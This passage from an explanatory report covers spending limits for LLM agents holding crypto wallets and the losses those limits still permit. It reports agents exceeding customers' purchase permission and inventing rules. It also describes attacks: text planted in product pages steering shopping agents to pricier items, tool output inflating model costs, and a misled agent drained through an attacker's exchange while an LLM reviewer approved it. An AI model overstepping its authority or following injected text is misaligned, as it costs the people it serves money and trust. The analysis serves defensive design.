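| Who can change the rule | The owner, and anyone who can upgrade the contract | The customer's administrators, and the company running the service | Whoever can authorize a new policy or replace the enclave's program |
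| What the rule can use | Calldata, on-chain records and balances after a call | Payment details, several chains' totals and human approval | Exact recipients and amounts on Bitcoin, coarser checks on Ethereum |
| What happens if someone bypasses the check | The network rejects the transaction, unless the contract has a bug | The network accepts a valid signature | The network accepts a valid signature |

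*Agent-to-Agent Finance* recommends that companies combine these approaches by keeping hard limits close to the wallet and more complex judgments off the blockchain. The hard limits could include time windows and the right to revoke the agent's access, while the off-chain checks could decide whether an unusual request needs a person's attention. According to the chapter, on-chain rules are easier to verify and enforce, but too rigid, expensive and public for many institutional policies.

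Off-chain checks can use information that the wallet doesn't have. A company could compare an invoice with a purchase order, or ask a person to review a supplier's first bill. The software can also record which policy version approved each payment. Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually let a company prove that a payment follows a policy without revealing the policy, though *Agent-to-Agent Finance* describes this as a specialized technique.

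A completed Ethereum standard could connect the two kinds of check. *ERC-8196* (Cronian and Johnson, 2026) lets the wallet execute a transaction only if it comes with cryptographic proof that the action complies with the owner's policy. The wallet still has to verify the proof properly, and the proof can't correct a bad policy.

In the example wallet, an off-chain service should be able to refuse a payment that the contract would allow, but not approve one that the contract would refuse. This order of authority matters more than the number of checks. If the service mistakes a forged invoice for a real one, the payment still has to go to a listed payee and fit under both caps. The company would lose this protection if it gave the service the owner key to raise a cap whenever a payment seemed reasonable.

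## Losses that the rules permit

Suppose all five premises hold, so the owner key is safe, the code has no bugs and every payment goes through it. An attacker who controls the model can still make the agent pay the data supplier 100 USDC for a forged invoice, and repeat this four times. The wallet accepts all five payments because the payee is on the whitelist and the amounts are within both caps.

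A permitted loss is a loss from transactions that all obey the rules. The term also covers harm from sending no transactions, since an agent that does nothing breaks no rule. A model can cause a permitted loss without an attacker, for example by misreading a bill.

### Paying for nothing and paying too much

A forged or duplicated invoice sends money to a business the company knows, which will often refund it or credit it against the next bill. Some payments buy nothing even without any fraud. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) examines the Machine Payments Protocol, which, like x402, lets a web server charge an agent for a request. In one test, the server accepted the payment and used up the one-time payment request, then failed to deliver and returned an error. The payment was final, and the agent could not claim what it had bought. The proposed fix is for the server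 to record the buyer's entitlement as soon as it accepts the money, so the agent can collect later without paying again.

An agent can also overpay for the right kind of product. *AgentLAB* (2026), a benchmark of attacks that unfold over many steps, planted persuasive text in the search results and product pages that a shopping agent read. Agents chose close to the cheapest option without this text, but moved to options two to three times as expensive when it was present. In one example, prices started at $13.71, and the agent paid $49.99 after reading claims such as "Premium lasts 3× longer". A cap of 100 USDC per payment would allow a purchase at either price.

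Ordinary sellers can also sway an agent without breaking into anything. According to *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), a "best-seller" claim, an endorsement or a carefully framed specification can influence what the agent recommends. These are forms of advertising, so a filter for hidden instructions may not flag them.

Models also buy too readily when nobody is pushing them. Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026), in *Preference Is Not Permission*, tested 16 models on delegated purchases of clothes and hotel rooms. Fifteen people acting as customers chose the most they would let the agent do: "don't buy", "confirm first" or "buy automatically". The models often exceeded that limit, even when they had reported that information about the customer's main concern was missing. Every price was below the customer's stated ceiling, so a cap at that ceiling would have stopped none of the purchases.

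When the only warning sign was a seller without ratings, Gemini 3.1 Pro never went ahead with the purchase, two Gemini 2.5 models did in about a quarter of cases, and the models most prone to overbuying did at least 93% of the time. The human choices are only a rough standard for comparison, because they come from people acting out a profile rather than customers spending their own money.

### Unpaid bills, wasted fees and inaction

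An attacker who uses up the daily cap early can keep the company from paying its real bills (see the section on caps). The cap doesn't limit the losses that follow. If the unpaid supplier cuts off its data and the company loses 3,000 USDC in sales, it has lost six times the daily cap.

Gas is a smaller loss, but it can have the same result. Post-conditions make gas easier to waste, because an attacker who keeps moving an exchange's price can make honest trades revert repeatedly. *Proof-Gated Signing* notes that this harassment can't take value beyond the guard's limits, though it can stop the agent from finishing its work. Keeping only a small ether balance limits the waste, but that balance runs out sooner, and then the agent can't pay anybody.

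The company also pays to run the model, and the wallet's caps don't cover that cost. *Persistent Billable State* (2026) studies "denial-of-wallet" attacks, in which text returned by a tool stays in the agent's history and adds to the cost of every later step. Suppose a malicious web page adds 50,000 tokens, and the agent then calls the model 100 more times. The company pays for up to 5 million extra tokens, or $15 at $3 per million. The remedy is to limit how much tool text the software keeps in the history, as well as what the agent may spend.

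A compromised model can also leave invoices unpaid. As Schneider's analysis implies, a rule that only blocks transactions can't force a payment. The company needs a reminder about unpaid bills that reaches the director without passing through the agent.

### The worst day for the example wallet

In the worst case, 500 USDC leaves the wallet in one calendar day and the company gets almost nothing for it. How much of the money the attacker receives depends on how it leaves.

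If the agent pays forged invoices, the money goes to the supplier or the cloud provider. The attacker collects it only if he is the supplier or has taken over the supplier's address.

Trades are more useful to the attacker. In the earlier sandwich attack, he put 2,500 USDC into a pool that held 2,500 USDC and 1 WETH, and the wallet lost about 75 USDC on a 100 USDC trade. If he put in 22,500 USDC instead, the wallet would receive about 0.0004 WETH, worth one dollar, and he would keep about 85 USDC after the exchange's 0.3% fees. He could repeat this five times in a day if other traders restored the pool's price between attacks.

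| How the model uses the day's 500 USDC | Company's loss | Attacker's gain, before gas |
|---|---|---|
| Pays the supplier for forged invoices | Up to 500 USDC, less any refund | Nothing |
| Does the same when the attacker controls the supplier's address | 500 USDC | 500 USDC |
| Buys WETH with no minimum while the attacker moves the price | About 495 USDC | About 425 USDC |
| Buys WETH with a minimum of 0.038 WETH per trade | At most 25 USDC | Less than 25 USDC |

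The losses in the table cannot all occur in full on the same day, because they share one daily cap. Gas fees are extra. If the account that pays them holds 0.02 ether, worth $50 at the table's price of $2,500 per ether, the worst-case loss for a day is about $550. The WETH that the wallet buys could also fall in price afterwards.

A list of approved payees helps the company even when it doesn't reduce the amount that leaves its account, because it limits who can receive the money. The company has a fair chance of recovering money from a supplier but almost no chance with an anonymous trader. An attacker who can't profit also has less reason to attack, although someone with a grudge may do it anyway.

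### Why trades need a loss limit of their own

The daily cap applies only to the amount sent in a trade, so a trade that returns one dollar's worth of WETH uses as much of the cap as a fair trade of the same size. Whitelisting the exchange doesn't prevent this loss, because the wallet can't control who profits on the other side of the trade.

Enzyme, a system for running investment funds on Ethereum, faced this problem with human fund managers. An older version of its *Known Risks & Mitigations* describes a manager who trades on an approved exchange, but through a pool in which he supplied all the tokens. The fund gets a terrible price and the manager collects the difference. The page recommends limiting how much value the fund may lose over a period, such as 5% in 24 hours.

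The example wallet could do the same by comparing what it paid with what it received:

```
value = received * oracle_price
loss = max(amount - value, 0)
if lost_today + loss > 25: revert
lost_today = lost_today + loss
```

The code runs after the trade, as a post-condition, and resets `lost_today` at midnight along with "spent today". One bad trade could use up the whole 25 USDC, but trading losses for the day would stop there. An apparent profit doesn't increase the allowance, since the oracle's price may just be out of date.

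Enzyme's *Policies* describes a working limit of this kind. Each fund chooses a tolerance, such as 10%, and the code adds up the value lost in trades. The recorded total then shrinks at a constant rate, which restores the full tolerance over seven days. A manager could therefore lose almost 20% of the fund in a week, with 10% lost at once and the rest as the tolerance is restored.

### The slow drain

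A limit on the loss from each trade doesn't limit the total loss, just as a cap on each payment doesn't limit total spending. *Proof-Gated Signing* tested this with an exchange that the attacker owned, which paid 98.5% of a fair price. The misled agent traded there 20 to 30 times and lost about 1.8% on each trade, including the trade's effect on the price. The guard, which signs only transactions whose results it can bound, allowed a loss of up to 3% plus $25 per transaction, so each trade was within its limit.

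The drain succeeded in nine of the ten variants. In the tenth, the first trade already lost too much. What stopped the other nine was the session budget of 5,000 dollars, which adds up losses across transactions:

| | Attacker's gain |
|---|---|
| No guard | $5,700 to $10,800 |
| Guard with a $5,000 session budget | $4,530 to $4,760 |

Spending stayed within the budget, but in the mildest variant the budget saved at most about 1,200 dollars. A lower budget would have saved more. The limit also applies per session, so an attacker who can start a second session gets a second budget.

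Checking each trade more closely wouldn't have helped, because honest traders who choose a shallow pool can also lose 1.8%. The LLM reviewer approved the drain in all five variants it reviewed, with or without a simulation. The plain whitelist stopped the drain only because the attacker's exchange wasn't listed. According to the preprint, a drain through a listed exchange would get past the whitelist too.

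Five such trades a day would cost the example wallet 9 USDC. That is well below the daily loss limit of 25 USDC, so the drain could continue all year and cost 3,285 USDC. A limit over a longer period separates the attack from honest trading better. The company buys WETH only to pay for gas, so suppose it needs one trade a month and loses 4 USDC each time. A total loss limit of 50 USDC, which only the director can renew, would last a year at that rate, but the drain would reach it on the sixth day.

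### Bad decisions that obey every limit

The best record of agents losing money within the rules, with no attacker involved, comes from the tests before DX Terminal Pro, a memecoin competition with 3,505 vaults. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* describes agents in those tests that followed the size and token limits and still made poor decisions.

The model's most common error was inventing rules. In 57% of decisions to sell, its written reasoning cited a rule that didn't exist, such as "Hierarchy rule #2" or "Rule A". DXRG removed legal-sounding wording from the prompt, told the model that its earlier decisions were not precedents, and forbade it to make up rules or thresholds. The share then fell to 3%.

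A second error came from the competition's own rules. The organizers periodically eliminated the token with the lowest total value, and its holders received compensation in proportion to their holdings. When a token called DOGPANTS crashed just before its elimination, holding it could pay more than selling, but the agents responded to the falling price with 4,938 sell orders in three hours. DXRG rewrote the prompt to explain the payout before mentioning the crash. Agents in the affected test group later invested 78.0% of their ether, up from 42.9%.

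Some agents instead traded too little. Fees were the main reason for 32.5% of decisions not to trade. DXRG brought that share below 10% by moving the fee into a passage about how much prices normally change in a day. The model cited the statement that every trade costs 2.3% in 3% of its reasoning when the statement was in the eighth paragraph, and in 74% when it was in the first.

The limits couldn't have fixed these problems. An order to sell a listed token, in an allowed amount and at an acceptable price, is valid even if the reason for it is imaginary. A cap on the number of trades might have slowed the DOGPANTS sales, but it would equally have slowed agents that were right to sell. The improvement came from changing the prompt, so soft constraints like prompts are worth the effort to improve the quality of agents' decisions, even though they can't provide security.

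An agent can also treat a limit in its prompt as a target. When DXRG told agents to "allocate up to 33%" to a token, some kept trading to get back to 33%. A company that tells its agent about the 500 USDC daily cap should make clear that the agent doesn't have to spend it all.

These percentages call for some caution because they rely on another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to label 4,900 samples of the agents' reasoning. The reasoning a model writes down also may not be what produced its decision. The researchers measured how often the errors occurred but not how much money they lost, and a sale justified by an invented rule can still turn out well.

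During the live competition, agents that each obeyed their limits could still do harm together. On the third day, 1,544 of the 3,454 active vaults bought a token called FEET within one hour. The agents didn't communicate, but they ran the same model and saw the same market data, and each purchase made the token look more popular to the next agent. On 3,878 occasions, at least ten vaults sold the same token within ten minutes, with each sale lowering the price for the next seller. Mao and colleagues point out that limits on individual agents can't prevent this, and suggest market-wide trading halts and a greater variety of models.

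### What tighter rules cost

Tightening the rules to prevent permitted losses also blocks some honest business. The guard in *Proof-Gated Signing* refused three of the 120 legitimate scenarios, all trades of $100,000 to $117,000 in a shallow pool. The trades actually cost 2.2% to 2.6%, within the 3% limit. The guard refused them because it allows for prices slightly worse than reported, and at the worst of those prices the cost would have exceeded the limit.

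The rules interfered more with honest transactions during longer use. In the preprint's five sessions of 40 random honest transactions each, 183 of the 200 went through. The session budget blocked nine, in three of the sessions, after only 23 to 31 transactions. Ordinary fees count as losses, so an honest agent gradually uses up the budget meant to limit theft. Four other refusals were for large trades, and the last four were correct because the agent had asked to withdraw more than it held. When prices in the pools drifted away from the oracle's prices, only 155 transactions went through.

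The guard also blocks a real bridge between blockchains because, as with the fake one, money leaves and nothing comes back immediately. The owner has to whitelist the real bridge by hand.

For a company that buys things, the larger loss may come from sellers that nobody thought to list. If the agent finds a 3 USDC data set from an unlisted seller that would save an employee an afternoon, the payment reverts. The director can approve such purchases one at a time, but that brings back human review. Customers seem to want some human review. Shimizu and colleagues cite a survey of 25,590 people in which 74% would delegate shopping tasks, but only about one in ten would let an agent complete a purchase alone. However, constant requests for confirmation tire the director, who then approves purchases without reading them.

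Shimizu and colleagues tried to reduce questions by learning where each person draws the line. After 30 to 40 examples of a person's choices, a simple program predicted their other choices with a median score of 0.79 out of 1, better than any combination of model and prompt they tested. What it learned about clothes didn't carry over to hotels. A program that is wrong this often shouldn't be able to override a cap, but it could decide which permitted purchases need a question first.

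The company could also let the agent buy from anyone through the small account suggested earlier for x402 payments, which is limited to 20 USDC a day. An attacker could then take up to that amount each day, or 7,300 USDC in a year if nobody noticed. Whether the risk is worthwhile depends on how often the agent finds something useful outside the whitelist, which the company can learn by counting the payments that revert because the payee isn't listed.

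### The objection that limits give false confidence

Critics can argue that such limits make an unsafe arrangement look safe. A director who hears that the agent "cannot override" its limits may conclude that the money is secure, even though the rules still permit a loss of 500 USDC a day.

Enzyme's documentation gives this objection some support. Enzyme used to describe its limit on trading losses as a way to slow down a malicious manager so that investors had time to notice and leave. It admitted on its older risk page that stopping theft altogether was extremely difficult without restricting managers too much. The code still enforces the limits on the blockchain, but Enzyme now calls them "operational guardrails, not a security boundary" against a malicious or compromised manager. It doesn't pay researchers who report a way for a manager to get around them. Enzyme's current *Known Risks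 & Mitigations* says managers "can drain funds by default".

If Enzyme is right about its own system, a fund that gave a manager's key to an LLM agent could lose everything, whatever limits it had set. But an Enzyme manager may be able to trade many assets on several exchanges and hold positions outside the fund's main account, and each of these adds a way to lose money. The example wallet can make only two kinds of call, one of which buys a single token, so the objection is much stronger for an agent that manages investments than for one that pays two suppliers.

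A company can still plan for a loss if it knows the maximum. If the director would notice a problem within 72 hours, at most 2,000 USDC can leave the example wallet, whereas an ordinary account could lose its whole balance. The company can compare the 2,000 USDC with what the agent saves, keep a reserve, or decide that the cap is too high.

This reply works for money that leaves the account. It doesn't cover losses from a supplier cutting off service or from a fall in the price of WETH, so the company has to estimate those separately.

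It also assumes that the director keeps checking. By the earlier bounds, a director who trusts the cap and so checks weekly instead of daily raises the possible loss from 1,000 USDC to 4,000, although the code hasn't changed. A lifetime cap would limit the loss even if he stopped checking, because once the agent reached it, payments would stop until he renewed the cap.
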